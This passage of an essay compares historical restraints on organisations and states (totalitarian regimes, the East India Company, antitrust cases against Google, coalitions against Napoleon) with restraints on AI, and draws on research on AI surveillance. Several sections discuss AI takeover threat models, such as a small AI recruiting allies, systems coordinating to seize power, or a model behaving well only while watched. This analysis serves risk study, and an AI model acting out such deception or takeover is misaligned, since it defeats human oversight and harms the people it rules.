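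The cigarette companies themselves kept their charters. Dissolving a large company would put its employees out of work and hurt the pension funds that own its shares, so governments very rarely do it. A firm that expects trouble can also register elsewhere.

### People whom nobody needs

Consent gives taxpayers and customers some protection from the organisations they support, but it does much less for people who have nothing to withhold. According to Borbáth and Dollbaum, Manekin and Mitts found in 2022 that nonviolent campaigns by excluded or minority ethnic groups succeeded less often than those by other groups. Prejudice may explain some of this, but a government can also do without a small, poor minority's work more easily than the majority's.

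Outsiders sometimes gain protection through people whom the ruler needs. American leaders in the 1960s depended little on Vietnamese villagers, but they needed American voters and drafted soldiers, whose growing opposition helped to end American involvement in the Vietnam War. The peace researcher Johan Galtung called such links between outsiders and rulers the "great chain of nonviolence". The links depend on sympathy for the outsiders, which in this case took years to become strong enough.

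Conquered people can withhold their cooperation if the conqueror wants their work. In January 1923, French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, Germany's main coal region, to collect unpaid reparations from the First World War. German miners and railway workers refused to cooperate, and for months the occupiers got much less coal than they wanted. The refusal also hurt the Germans, though La Boétie had promised that people would lose nothing by refusing. Their government was printing money to support the strikers, which helped to destroy the currency, and it gave up in September.

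Refusing to work did not protect people whose conquerors wanted only their land. Settlers in much of North America and Australia had little need for the labour of the people already living there, and drove them out or killed them. The settlers' governments also depended on consent, but mainly that of the settlers, who wanted the land.

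## Totalitarian states: how near collective agents have come to full control at home

The settlers' governments had to listen to the settlers because they needed them. In the twentieth century several governments needed their people's work just as much, yet left them almost no way to withhold it. None of these governments took over the world, but at home they came closer to a takeover than any company has, using human soldiers, police and clerks, any of whom could in principle have refused.

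Such states are usually called totalitarian, a term that doesn't fit most dictatorships. A discussion published by the political scientist Yascha Mounk traces the distinction to the Spanish sociologist Juan Linz, who lived under Francisco Franco's dictatorship and realised that it was quite different from Nazi Germany or Stalin's Soviet Union. Franco jailed his opponents but mostly left people's private lives alone if they stayed out of politics.

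In *The totalitarian threat*, a chapter in a 2008 book on global catastrophes, the economist Bryan Caplan argued that totalitarian rulers want to change people as well as govern them. By his count, such governments killed over 100 million civilians, and they needed only a small fraction of this brutality to stay in power. They used the rest to turn ordinary, selfish people into willing servants. Nobody wants to change that much, so the rulers had to threaten terrible punishments and made the threats credible by carrying them out on a massive scale.

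Another economist, Ronald Wintrobe, thought that when people grow richer and more loyal, a "tinpot" dictator can relax his control, because he wants only enough to stay in office and enjoy its luxuries. Wintrobe thought a totalitarian ruler would use the extra loyalty to increase his control, because he wants as much power as he can get.

### How the control works

A totalitarian party puts its own organisation wherever people might otherwise form one. The Soviet Communist Party had a cell in every large factory and army unit. The fullest version today is in North Korea, which *Situation of human rights in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (UN human rights office, 2025) describes from interviews with 314 people who had left. Everyone must join a body affiliated with the ruling party, such as the women's union, and attend a weekly self-criticism session. There are no independent civil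 society groups. Official turnout at elections, which often have a single candidate, is above 99%.

The state also controls jobs and food. Leon Trotsky, a former Soviet leader, wrote from exile in 1936 that where the state is the only employer, opposition means slow starvation. In North Korea, men outside the army and unmarried women must work in state workplaces, and the law punishes absence. Since 2020 the government has taken over most of the grain trade from private sellers. More than 40% of North Koreans are undernourished.

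Punishing families deters people who would risk their own lives but not their relatives'. Stalin's secret police went after the friends and relatives of supposed enemies (Meduza, 2017) and sent the wives of convicted "traitors" to labour camps. North Korea still runs at least four political prison camps, which hold relatives of the accused, although witnesses told OHCHR that officials had applied family punishment less strictly in recent years.

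Informers make it dangerous to plan anything with other people. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff at its height, according to EBSCO, a reference publisher. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) reports the historian Helmut Müller-Enbergs's estimate that it had 189,000 informers in 1989, in a country of 16 million. That is about one staff member for every 176 people, and one staff member or informer for every 57.

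Suppose 20 people must know about a plan to resist, and the police learn of it if any of them is an informer. If one person in 57 reports to the police, the plan stays secret about 70% of the time. But the Stasi put its informers where it expected trouble. In a church group where one member in ten was an informer, the plan would stay secret only 12% of the time. The difficulty of keeping a secret among many people restrains the leaders of an ordinary organisation, since one honest clerk can expose them, but in East Germany it protected the leaders from everybody else.

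Stasi informers reached the top of East Germany's opposition. Wolfgang Schnur, a lawyer who had defended dissidents, hoped to become head of government after the free election of March 1990. Jens Gieseke, in his history of the Stasi, describes how Schnur was exposed as an informer in the last days of the campaign. People who confided in Schnur in the 1980s had good reason to trust him, but their secrets still reached the Stasi.

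### The Soviet terror of 1937 and 1938

Stalin's government killed people in enormous numbers, whereas East Germany mostly watched them. In *Victims of the Soviet Penal System in the Pre-War Years*, Getty, Rittersporn and Zemskov (1993) used newly opened police archives to replace estimates that had differed by millions. The security police arrested 1,575,259 people in 1937 and 1938, and courts and police tribunals convicted 85% of them. There were 681,692 documented executions, which is more than 900 a day and about one person in 240 in a population of roughly 165 million. Getty and colleagues warned that the records were incomplete.

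Much of the killing followed a plan with numerical targets. On 30 July 1937 Nikolai Yezhov, the head of the secret police, ordered his regional offices to round up former rich peasants, criminals and other "anti-Soviet elements". *Yezhov's initial quotas for 1st and 2nd category arrests, July 1937*, from The Dmitriev Affair, a website about a Russian historian who searched for the mass graves, gives the original totals as 75,950 people to shoot and 193,000 to imprison. Regional officials kept asking Moscow for larger quotas, and the operation, planned for four months, lasted sixteen. By the end they had sentenced 767,000 people and shot 387,000 of them, about five times the original target for executions.

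The human veto therefore failed, and officials who might have dragged their feet instead competed to exceed the plan, because an official who found too few enemies could look like one himself. Ordinary people could not protect themselves by obeying, since the police had to fill quotas whether or not anyone had done anything. Their best hope was to avoid notice or to denounce a neighbour first.

Stalin also removed the people whose refusal could have stopped him. The police imprisoned or shot a large share of the party's Central Committee, the military high command and the senior bureaucracy. In laboratory experiments on obedience, people who refused faced nothing worse than an awkward scene, and many still obeyed. A Soviet general who refused could expect to die, and he had no safe way to find out whether his colleagues agreed with him. Even Yezhov, who ran the terror, was not safe. According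 to Paul Gregory's *Lenin's Brain*, Stalin needed a scapegoat for its excesses, so he dismissed Yezhov in November 1938. Yezhov was shot in February 1940.

### What the ruler cannot find out

The more people fear a ruler, the less they will tell him, so he can't know who supports him or how many people would join a revolt. Wintrobe called this the dictator's dilemma. The ruler can try to buy loyalty, but people who take his money have reason to exaggerate their devotion. Wintrobe concluded that dictators tend to overpay the groups they depend on, because they can never be sure how much is enough.

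The economist Timur Kuran described the same problem from the subjects' side and called it preference falsification. People praise the government in public and hate it in private, and each of them sees only the others' praise. The ruler looks safe until some event lets a few people show what they think. Dissent can then spread as in Granovetter's model, and nobody can see each person's threshold for joining in beforehand.

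East Germany is the best example because its police were so well informed. The Stasi had good information about its existing opponents, and in June 1989 it counted about 2,500 people in the country's opposition groups, but it had almost no information about who would become an opponent. On 9 October some 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the security forces did not fire. The Berlin Wall opened a month later.

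### The false harvests of the Great Leap Forward

Officials also lie to the ruler, and the worst known result was in China. In 1958 Mao Zedong began the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise the country within a few years. It gathered peasants into huge communes and set impossible grain targets. About half a million people had just lost their jobs or freedom in a campaign against "rightists", so few local officials wanted to report a disappointing harvest.

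That August newspapers announced that a commune in Macheng, a county in Hubei province, had grown about 277 tonnes of rice per hectare, roughly a hundred times a normal crop. Local people had dug up nearly ripe plants from many fields and packed them into one. By the end of the year the government claimed a national harvest of 375 million tonnes, when the true figure was about 200 million.

The lies did harm because the government took its share of grain based on the reported harvest and, thinking it had plenty, sowed about a tenth less land with grain in 1959.

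| | 1957 | 1959 |
|---|---|---|
| Harvest (million tonnes, later official figures) | 195 | 170 |
| Grain the state took | 48 | 67 |
| Share of the harvest | 25% | 40% |
| Left in the villages | 147 | 103 |

The harvest fell by 13%, but the grain left in the villages fell by 30%, not counting what the state later sold back. Estimates of deaths from the famine that followed range from about 15 million to 45 million, and many demographers put the figure near 30 million.

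The government could have found out sooner. In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote Mao a private letter that criticised the exaggerated reports. Mao dismissed him and began another campaign against "rightists". As a result, officials lied more, and the state took its largest share of the harvest that year. Historians disagree about how much Mao knew by then and how much he refused to hear.

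A dictator can be badly informed and still keep power. Villagers starved because Mao was badly informed, but he ruled for another 17 years, and no revolt came close to removing him. The dictator's dilemma is therefore a weak reason not to fear total control, though people sometimes argue that a ruler who knows so little must be weaker than he looks.

### How these regimes ended

| | Years | What ended or changed it |
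|---|---|---|
| Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge | 1975–1979 | Vietnam invaded |
| Nazi Germany | 1933–1945 | Allied armies conquered it |
| Soviet Union under Stalin | about 1929–1953 | Stalin died, and his successors ended mass killing; the party lost power in 1991 |
| China under Mao | 1949–1976 | Mao died, and Deng Xiaoping loosened control; the party still rules |
| East Germany | 1949–1990 | The Soviet Union stopped propping it up, and crowds filled the streets |
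| North Korea | 1948 to the present | Nothing has yet; power has passed from father to son twice |

Caplan asked whether most such regimes were short-lived inherently or by accident. In a summary posted on Econlib (2005), he wrote that totalitarianism would be among the most important global catastrophic risks if a future ruler could learn from these regimes' mistakes.

Caplan thought succession was the weak point of totalitarian regimes, because their founders were fanatics and the heirs usually are not. He explained why in a later Econlib post, *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*. Revolutions select for bloodthirsty risk-takers who believe in the cause, while a stable regime attracts cautious careerists, who outnumber the believers after about two generations. In another Econlib post, he wrote that he has long maintained that the Soviet Union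 would still exist if its last leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had been a self-confident Stalinist.

The heirs lose faith partly because they can see how other countries live. A totalitarian state could isolate itself, but then it would fall behind its rivals in technology and wealth. If it stays open enough to keep up, its future leaders learn that people elsewhere are richer and freer. Caplan called this the totalitarian dilemma.

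A totalitarian world state would have no foreign army to conquer it, no richer neighbour to envy and no rival to fall behind. Caplan therefore saw any movement towards world government as the main political danger, even if people began it to deal with some other threat to humanity. He saw the main technological danger as anything that solved the problem of succession, such as drugs that let a dictator live much longer. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, published by the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, adds that better lie detectors could let a regime promote only true believers.

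In a passage he quoted on Econlib (2008), Caplan gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand, though he admitted this was guesswork. 80,000 Hours thinks the risk is much lower because most long-lasting regimes would not be truly perpetual, but Caplan's estimate also covers regimes that eventually end. A reader of his 2005 summary made the better objection that dictators justify their powers by pointing to a foreign enemy, which a world state would not have.

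North Korea counts against part of Caplan's argument because its government has survived for decades despite falling very far behind South Korea. It has nuclear weapons to deter invasion and China as a trading partner. Kim Jong Un's schooling in Switzerland did not soften his rule. Escapees told OHCHR that they had hoped for something better when he took power in 2011, but purges began in 2013, and by the end of the 2010s the government's control was the tightest in decades. A hereditary ruler may have more to lose from reform than a party official does. One case in six is too few to say how often a totalitarian state would follow this course.

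### Whether surveillance AI strengthens control

The Stasi needed 280,000 people to watch 16 million. Software can do much of this work, and *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that AI has dramatically cut the cost and labour of mass surveillance. It is harder to measure whether AI surveillance also makes a regime safer. Police buy more of it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison might show the most unrest where there are the most cameras.

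Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, found a way round this in China. They matched records of local unrest with police contracts for facial recognition, and confirmed that police bought more of it in the three months after unrest. They then used the weather, which the police cannot choose. When protests are breaking out somewhere in China, some kinds of local weather make people in a given place more likely to protest. The researchers compared how much this weather raised unrest in places with more and less facial recognition.

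The weather raised unrest less where the police had bought more AI. An increase of one standard deviation in a place's stock of police AI cut the effect of the weather by about a quarter, and an increase in both AI and high-resolution cameras cut it by at least half. Cameras alone made no difference, and neither did AI bought by other government departments. The estimate of a quarter is imprecise, and in the simplest version of the analysis it narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Beraja and colleagues cautioned that they were not attributing China's political stability mainly to AI.

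The finding about police jobs may matter more in the long run. A year after buying facial recognition, police departments were hiring significantly fewer people, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. A department with fewer patrol officers has fewer people who might refuse to arrest a neighbour.

A later paper, *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* by the political scientist Eddie Yang, argues that autocrats have an "authoritarian data problem", which is preference falsification again. AI learns from what people write, and frightened people don't write what they think. Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023) describes how Yang tested this with 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, and a model that a Chinese company used to score posts for political sensitivity. The model was less accurate where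 there had been more censorship. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), the loss of accuracy was larger in a crisis, when people reveal their real opinions and the censors need the model most.

Yang also found that more data of the same kind did not easily fix the problem, but that data from freer countries helped. Carnegie Endowment (2026) likewise suggests that censors could train on posts from X or Facebook, though only up to a point. If so, a totalitarian world state would not have to worry about the example of freer countries, but it would also lack their free speech, which today's autocrats can use to train their censors.

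Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, think the problem lies in prediction itself. Suppose a system scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats, and judges each person correctly 99% of the time. It will catch about ten real threats and flag about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one flag in a thousand is right. If the police chase every flag, they anger thousands of innocent people. If they set the system to flag fewer people, they miss some real opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect regimes to swing between these two policies, and they argue that better AI cannot remove the trade-off.

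The arithmetic is right for a single scan, but it is less conclusive than they suggest. A second, independent check that was also 99% accurate would cut the number of innocent people flagged from 10,000 to about 100, and a third would leave about one. Real checks are not independent, since a person who looks suspicious in one way often looks suspicious in another. Still, repeated checking is impractical now mostly because there are too few human analysts, and AI that could read and question as well as an analyst would relieve that shortage.

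Their argument also assumes a government that is reluctant to punish innocent people. China's government is somewhat reluctant, as it showed in December 2022 when it abandoned most of its pandemic controls after nationwide protests. Stalin's police, by contrast, shot hundreds of thousands of people to fill quotas, and the fear of being next helped keep others quiet.

A different worry for dictators is that terror works only on people. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will leave authoritarian states less secure because no regime can threaten an autonomous AI into obedience. No measurements support this prediction, and it depends on the AI having aims that its owners cannot control. Regimes don't need to threaten software that simply does what the police tell it, such as facial recognition.

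### Vetoes and rivals

Stalin and Mao, at the height of their power, never came close to being removed by officials who refused to obey them. German officers tried to kill Hitler with a bomb in July 1944, when he was already losing the war, but he survived and his police executed several thousand people. Members' refusals mattered more when leaders were divided, dying or unwilling to shoot, as in Leipzig in 1989. Terror seems to keep members from stopping a ruler by refusing to obey, for as long as he is willing to use it and his subordinates expect him to win.

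For now, people resist by cheating. North Koreans pay their managers to let them skip work and earn money elsewhere. Almost all the former senior officials whom OHCHR interviewed admitted that taking bribes was unavoidable, and a bribe was often the only way to travel or to avoid punishment for watching a foreign film. This limited freedom shrinks as machines replace the officials who take the bribes. OHCHR reports that better surveillance technology and greater determination have already helped the authorities punish people more rigorously for foreign media.

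A ruler can also bring in people who have no ties to the crowd, unlike the commanders in Moscow in 1991, who balked at storming a building surrounded by their own citizens. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe how millions of Iranians joined protests in all 31 provinces in January 2026, although the government had installed AI-driven cameras to enforce its dress code. The government survived by firing on the protesters with live ammunition and using foreign militias, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

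The other restraint came from outside. Foreign armies destroyed two of the six regimes in the table, and East Germany fell when its people could compare their lives with those of West Germans and the Soviet Union would no longer send tanks. Even Mao's successors could see from Japan and Hong Kong what China was missing. Every totalitarian state so far has had neighbours, so we cannot know from the record how long one would last without them. But North Korea, a state staffed entirely by human beings, has held its people down for 78 years and passed power to the founder's grandson.

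## How states hold firms down: chartered companies, antitrust and the control of force

No company today governs a country as the Kim family governs North Korea, partly because no government would let a company raise the army it would need. But from the seventeenth century, several European states gave companies charters that let them trade, tax, fight and rule overseas. One of them, the English East India Company, ended up ruling most of India.

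### How a trading company came to rule India

Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company on 31 December 1600 and gave it the sole right among her subjects to trade east of the Cape of Good Hope. Charles II later let it command troops, make war on non-Christian rulers, coin money and try people in its settlements. But in 1686 it went to war with the Mughal Empire, which then ruled most of India, and lost. The emperor Aurangzeb let it resume trading in 1690, after it begged his pardon and paid a fine of 150,000 rupees.

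Aurangzeb died in 1707, and his empire broke up into provinces whose rulers obeyed the emperor in name only and fought one another. The company could now deal with them one at a time. Bengal was the richest. Its nawab, or ruler, Siraj ud-Daulah, objected that the company was fortifying Calcutta without his permission and abusing a tax exemption, and in 1756 he seized the town. Robert Clive retook it for the company, then plotted against the nawab with his bankers and one of his generals, Mir Jafar. At Plassey in June 1757, Clive's 3,000 men faced about 50,000, but most of the nawab's army did not fight. The company made Mir Jafar nawab, and he gave Clive £234,000. A later nawab, Mir Qasim, tried to stop the company's traders from dodging his taxes, and the company drove him out. At Buxar in 1764 it beat Mir Qasim, the ruler of neighbouring Awadh and the Mughal emperor together.

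In August 1765 the defeated emperor granted the company the right to collect the taxes of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa, in return for 2.6 million rupees a year. Clive expected about £1.65 million a year to be left over. The company had been shipping silver from Britain to pay for Indian cloth, but now it could buy the cloth with Indian taxes and spend the rest on soldiers, who conquered more land to tax. It had about 3,000 regular troops in 1750, 26,000 in 1763 and 67,000 in 1778. A widely quoted figure for 1803 is 260,000, about twice the size of the British army at the time, but a lower count of 154,500 for 1806 would make the two armies much closer in size. Most of the company's soldiers were Indians, known as sepoys, serving under British officers.

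Other chartered companies also conquered territory, on a smaller scale. The Dutch East India Company conquered the Banda Islands in 1621 to control the nutmeg trade and killed, enslaved or drove out nearly all of the roughly 15,000 inhabitants. The British South Africa Company conquered much of what is now Zimbabwe in the 1890s and governed it until 1923.

Internal limits did little to restrain the East India Company. A letter between London and Calcutta could take six months each way, but this delay mostly weakened the directors in London, who disliked expensive wars, and left the men in India free to start them. Richard Wellesley, governor-general from 1798, conquered so much territory that the directors turned against him. He left in 1805, and the company kept most of the land. The people who paid the taxes had no say in any of this. A famine in 1769 and 1770 killed at least a million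 people in Bengal and perhaps several times as many. Warren Hastings, who took over the government there in 1772, reported that the company still collected more revenue in 1771 than before the famine.

### How Parliament took control

The company was much more vulnerable in London than in Calcutta. Its monopoly depended on a charter that Parliament could change, and its directors and shareholders lived under British law. It used its money to protect itself. In 1695 the House of Commons impeached the Duke of Leeds, a leading minister, over a bribe of 5,000 guineas to help the company get a new charter, though he was never convicted.

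By 1772 the East India Company had overspent on wars and dividends, its warehouses were full of unsold tea, and a banking crisis had made it hard to borrow. It asked the government for a loan. Parliament lent it £1.4 million the next year, with conditions, and over the following decades took away the company's powers one by one.

| Act | What it did |
|---|---|
| 1773 (Regulating Act) | Capped dividends until the company repaid the loan, named a governor-general and council for Bengal, and made the directors show ministers their letters about government and war |
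| 1784 | Set up a Board of Control in London with the final say over the company's armies, taxes and government |
| 1813 | Opened trade with India to other British merchants, leaving the company its monopoly on tea and on trade with China |
| 1833 | Ended that monopoly and all the company's trading, and left it governing India on behalf of the Crown |
| 1858 | Transferred India and the company's army to the Crown |

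The East India Company could still resist Parliament. In 1783 it campaigned against a bill that would have handed its affairs to commissioners chosen by Parliament. George III let it be known that he would treat any lord who voted for the bill as an enemy, and the Lords rejected it. He then dismissed the ministers who had proposed it.

The company's own soldiers eventually turned on it. In May 1857, a hundred years after Plassey, sepoys of the Bengal Army mutinied at Meerut. By one count, all but about 8,000 of that army's 139,000 Indian soldiers joined the rebellion or had to be disarmed. Few organisations have faced refusal on that scale. The rebellion discredited the company but didn't free India. Troops from Britain helped to crush it, and the British government took over what the company had conquered.

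The company gave in to the British government, even though its army may have been larger than Britain's, because its soldiers were in India and the Royal Navy controlled the sea route home. Its officers also had families and property in Britain and hoped to retire there. The nawabs of Bengal had also been the company's lawful regulators and had tried to enforce their tax laws on it, but they had no such hold on it and were too weak to stop it from overthrowing them.

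Being subject to a stronger state did not stop the company from doing harm. The Act of 1784 declared that schemes of conquest in India were "repugnant to the wish, the honour and policy" of the nation, but the company conquered far more land after the Act than before it. Parliament mostly protected British taxpayers, merchants and ministers. The Act of 1858 transferred the company's rule to the Crown, and Indians remained under foreign rule until 1947.

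### Why firms have no armies now

In 1919 the sociologist Max Weber defined the state as the body that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of force in its territory. Modern governments hire private guards and military contractors, but they keep much larger forces of their own, and a contractor that turns on its government usually loses.

Russia came close to an exception in June 2023. The Wagner Group, a private military company that had done some of the hardest fighting in Ukraine, rebelled after the defence ministry ordered its men to sign contracts with the state. Its fighters took over a military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don, shot down several aircraft and drove to within about 200 kilometres of Moscow. Its leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin, called off the march within a day and died in a plane crash two months later. Vladimir Putin said afterwards that the state had paid Wagner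 86 billion roubles in a year. The revolt shows that a private army can be very dangerous, but Wagner also depended heavily on the government it threatened.

A state can act against an unarmed firm very quickly if the law already gives officials the power. On 9 March 2023 customers of Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets, tried to withdraw $42 billion. Regulators closed the bank the next morning. Banks operate under a licence, and a supervisor can take over a failing one without first winning a lawsuit.

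### Breaking up a company

Governments find it much harder to act against a company that is merely too powerful. By about 1880 Standard Oil controlled some 90% of American oil refining. In 1892 Ohio's supreme court ordered Standard Oil's Ohio company to leave the trust through which John D. Rockefeller and his partners ran the whole group. In 1899 the group put its businesses under a company in New Jersey, whose laws allowed one company to own others. The federal government sued in 1906 under the Sherman Act, the antitrust law of 1890. In May 1911 the US Supreme Court upheld an order that split Standard Oil into 34 companies.

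The break-up succeeded in ending single control of the group, but it came 21 years after the law passed. By then, competitors using oil from new fields had already cut Standard's share of refining to about two-thirds. The break-up didn't hurt the owners. Rockefeller kept his stake in all the pieces, and their shares soared. The two largest pieces merged in 1999 to form ExxonMobil.

The last American break-up on that scale was that of the telephone company AT&T, which agreed to be broken up and split in 1984. More recently the government has won two cases against Google without getting a break-up in either. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. The Justice Department asked him to make Google sell its browser, Chrome, but he refused in September 2025. His caution came largely from his belief that AI "answer engines" were already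 competing with Google, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Google's corporate parent posts first-ever quarter with $100B in revenue*. He banned exclusive deals and ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors, but let it keep paying Apple and others to make it the default search engine.

The second case concerned the software that sells advertising space on websites. The Justice Department and 17 states asked Judge Leonie Brinkema to make Google sell its ad exchange, which runs the auctions, and its publisher server, which websites use to manage the space they sell. She refused in September 2026. According to Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, Brinkema thought a sale would be too complex and that AI might disrupt the market anyway. She ordered Google to make its products work with competitors' products, share data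 with them and stop favouring its own exchange, all under a court-appointed monitor. The order lasts six years, compared with the fifteen the plaintiffs requested. Montoya, who wanted a break-up, objected that Google had repeatedly replaced one way of favouring itself with another. The Department of Justice (2026) called the result "substantial relief" and said it was still considering its options. Constantin (2026), in *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*, notes that the European Commission believes only a sale would fix the same conduct.

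Neither case is over. MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) reports that Google wants the appeals court to overturn the finding that it monopolised search, while MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that the government wants the court to end Google's payments to Apple. According to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*, the two sides jointly asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December 2026, more than six years after the government filed the case in October 2020. Google has also appealed in the advertising case. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* reports that American enforcers have failed in all three of their attempts to break up a large technology company, with trials against Amazon and Apple still to come. The third failure was against Meta, which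 owns Facebook and won its case in November 2025.

Google has obeyed the courts so far, so these cases don't show that it is stronger than the state. They do show that judges are reluctant to use their strongest power. Both judges also expected AI to help restrain Google, which is itself one of the leading AI developers.

### Hanson's case for law and competition

Robin Hanson thinks this sort of restraint works well enough for organisations and will for AI. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes him as saying that large organisations are hard to control but competition between them keeps them tolerable. He expects AI to come from many such ventures, and he expects their owners to test their products in order to sell them and customers to leave if the products behave badly.

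The law gives AI makers a second reason to be careful. In an example from AISafety.info, somebody asks a household robot to put a knife in the dishwasher and the robot stabs them. The family sues and buys a different brand next time, and manufacturers eventually learn to prevent such accidents. Hanson accepts that a venture's AI might occasionally escape its owners' control in something like a coup. He thinks people would be fine as long as each venture was only a small part of the world.

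Hanson has defended that condition mainly by arguing that technology advances in small steps. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview, he said that even the most cited academic papers receive a fairly small share of all citations, and that the best locomotives improved fairly smoothly over time. In his 2023 Quillette essay he put the chance that one AI would suddenly outgrow everything else at much less than 1%, because it would take an advance that was very large, improved almost every ability and stayed secret inside one project, and each of these is rare. He also said in the interview that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, which now looks like a poor forecast. His argument about small steps does not depend on that date, though he expected people to have much longer to adjust.

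In what economists call the agency problem, an owner has to find a contract that makes a manager behave when the manager knows more than the owner and wants different things. Hanson also said that research on this problem doesn't support the common assumption that it gets worse as the manager gets cleverer. He may be right about the research, but the usual models assume that a court will enforce the contract, and that assumption is in dispute.

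### Where the law runs out

Liability has a limit even when the courts work perfectly, because nobody can pay more than they have. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion is deciding whether to release a system that has a 1% chance of causing $100 trillion of damage. The expected damage is

0.01 × $100 trillion = $1 trillion

but the most the company can lose is everything it owns, so its expected loss is only

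0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion

A developer that expects to make $50 billion from releasing an AI may go ahead even if the expected damage is twenty times the profit, because it cannot pay damages beyond its assets. Lawyers call this the judgment-proof problem. As a partial remedy, Hanson has suggested making developers insure themselves and raising the damages for smaller accidents that show warning signs of a runaway AI. If each sign doubled the damages, an accident that did $1 million of harm and showed four signs would cost the developer $16 million. This would give companies a good reason to fix early problems, if there are early accidents to learn from.

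Courts cannot award damages for a harm that disables them. AISafety.info points out that nobody can switch to a competing product if the first one has dismantled the army and the judiciary. The nawabs of Bengal had laws, tax collectors and a much larger army than the East India Company's, but when a nawab tried to regulate the company, it replaced him. The law restrained the company only where the company could neither evade nor overturn it.

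The conquest of Bengal also weakens Hanson's condition that each venture should be a small part of the world. The East India Company was tiny beside the Mughal provinces in 1757, but it won because their rulers were divided and some of their commanders and bankers preferred to deal with it. A small but capable AI might likewise find people, or other AI systems, willing to help it against the rest. AISafety.info adds that even if AI improves smoothly, many systems might reach a point where they could coordinate to take power, and having many separate ventures would then not protect anybody.

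*Contra Hanson* assumes an AI far more intelligent than any organisation. In the discussion below it, a commenter who appears to be Hanson replied that this assumed what his critics had to prove. The commenter argued that an AI becomes dominant only after it has outgrown the others, so its intelligence cannot explain why its owners failed to notice it growing. Another commenter answered that owners could easily miss the growth without being outwitted, because they had no reliable way to measure dangerous abilities and no automatic switch to stop a training run. The first commenter said that businesses track their revenue closely and would soon notice customers leaving. The other did not expect an AI planning a takeover to annoy the customers beforehand.

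That last answer seems right. Unhappy customers will expose the robot that stabs people, but somebody has to inspect the system itself to detect one that behaves well only until it no longer has to.

### Outside auditors for AI companies

The American government has begun to ask for such inspection, though only by agreement. In September 2026 six companies signed an AI accord with the White House, which set up a task force in October to follow it. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the task force would be led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal agencies that bring antitrust cases. *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) says it had 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities.

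The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the task force met the companies. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, lists them as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Each agreed that by 31 December 2026 it would form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. By then each will also announce how it plans to introduce controls, including checks that its models do not get into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have an independent committee of the board review their compliance by the same date.

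The pledges are voluntary, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline. The companies also hire the auditors themselves. Public companies choose their financial auditors in much the same way, which usually works, but the energy company Enron paid its accountants, Arthur Andersen, $52 million in 2000, and they approved its accounts until shortly before it collapsed. On paper, the European Union has gone further with its AI Act, passed in 2024, which is binding and allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover for developers of general-purpose models.

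All six companies are easier for governments to control than the East India Company was. They have no soldiers, and their executives, bank accounts and most of their computers are in countries whose courts have authority over the companies. Parliament first gained real power over the East India Company in 1773, because the company needed a loan. The American government could make the accord compulsory by passing a law, without waiting for any of the six to need money.

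## How states hold each other down, and when that fails

Courts can order Google to share its data, but they can't make the United States or China do something they seriously resist. Powerful states are held back mostly by other states. When one grows strong enough to threaten the rest, they can join forces against it, which scholars of international relations call balancing. A state can also balance alone, by raising a larger army or copying the methods of the state it fears. The American theorist Kenneth Waltz thought that states had always behaved this way. If he was right, no state could take over the world, because each step towards doing so would turn more states against it.

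### The coalitions against France

Between 1792 and 1815, European states formed seven coalitions against France, the first of them before Napoleon came to power. After the Revolution, France conscripted ordinary citizens, taxed them directly and promoted officers by merit, which gave it a great advantage over enemies with smaller armies led mostly by aristocrats.

| Coalition | What happened |
|---|---|
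| 1792–1797 | Prussia and Spain made peace separately in 1795. Napoleon beat Austria in Italy, which left Britain almost alone. |
| 1798–1802 | Russia quarrelled with Austria and withdrew. France beat Austria, and Britain made peace. |
| 1805 | Napoleon beat Austria and Russia at Austerlitz while Prussia stayed neutral. |
| 1806–1807 | Prussia fought while Austria stayed neutral, and lost at Jena. Russia lost at Friedland and became Napoleon's ally. |
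| 1809 | Austria fought with British help but no other great power beside it, and lost at Wagram. |
| 1813–1814 | Russia, Prussia, Austria, Sweden and Britain fought together, took Paris and forced Napoleon to abdicate. |
| 1815 | Napoleon returned, and the allies beat him at Waterloo. |

The early coalitions fell apart because each member hoped the others would do the fighting. In late 1805 a Prussian envoy set out with an ultimatum for Napoleon. After Napoleon won at Austerlitz, the envoy signed an alliance with him instead, and Prussia received Hanover, which belonged to the British king. Less than a year later Napoleon destroyed Prussia's army.

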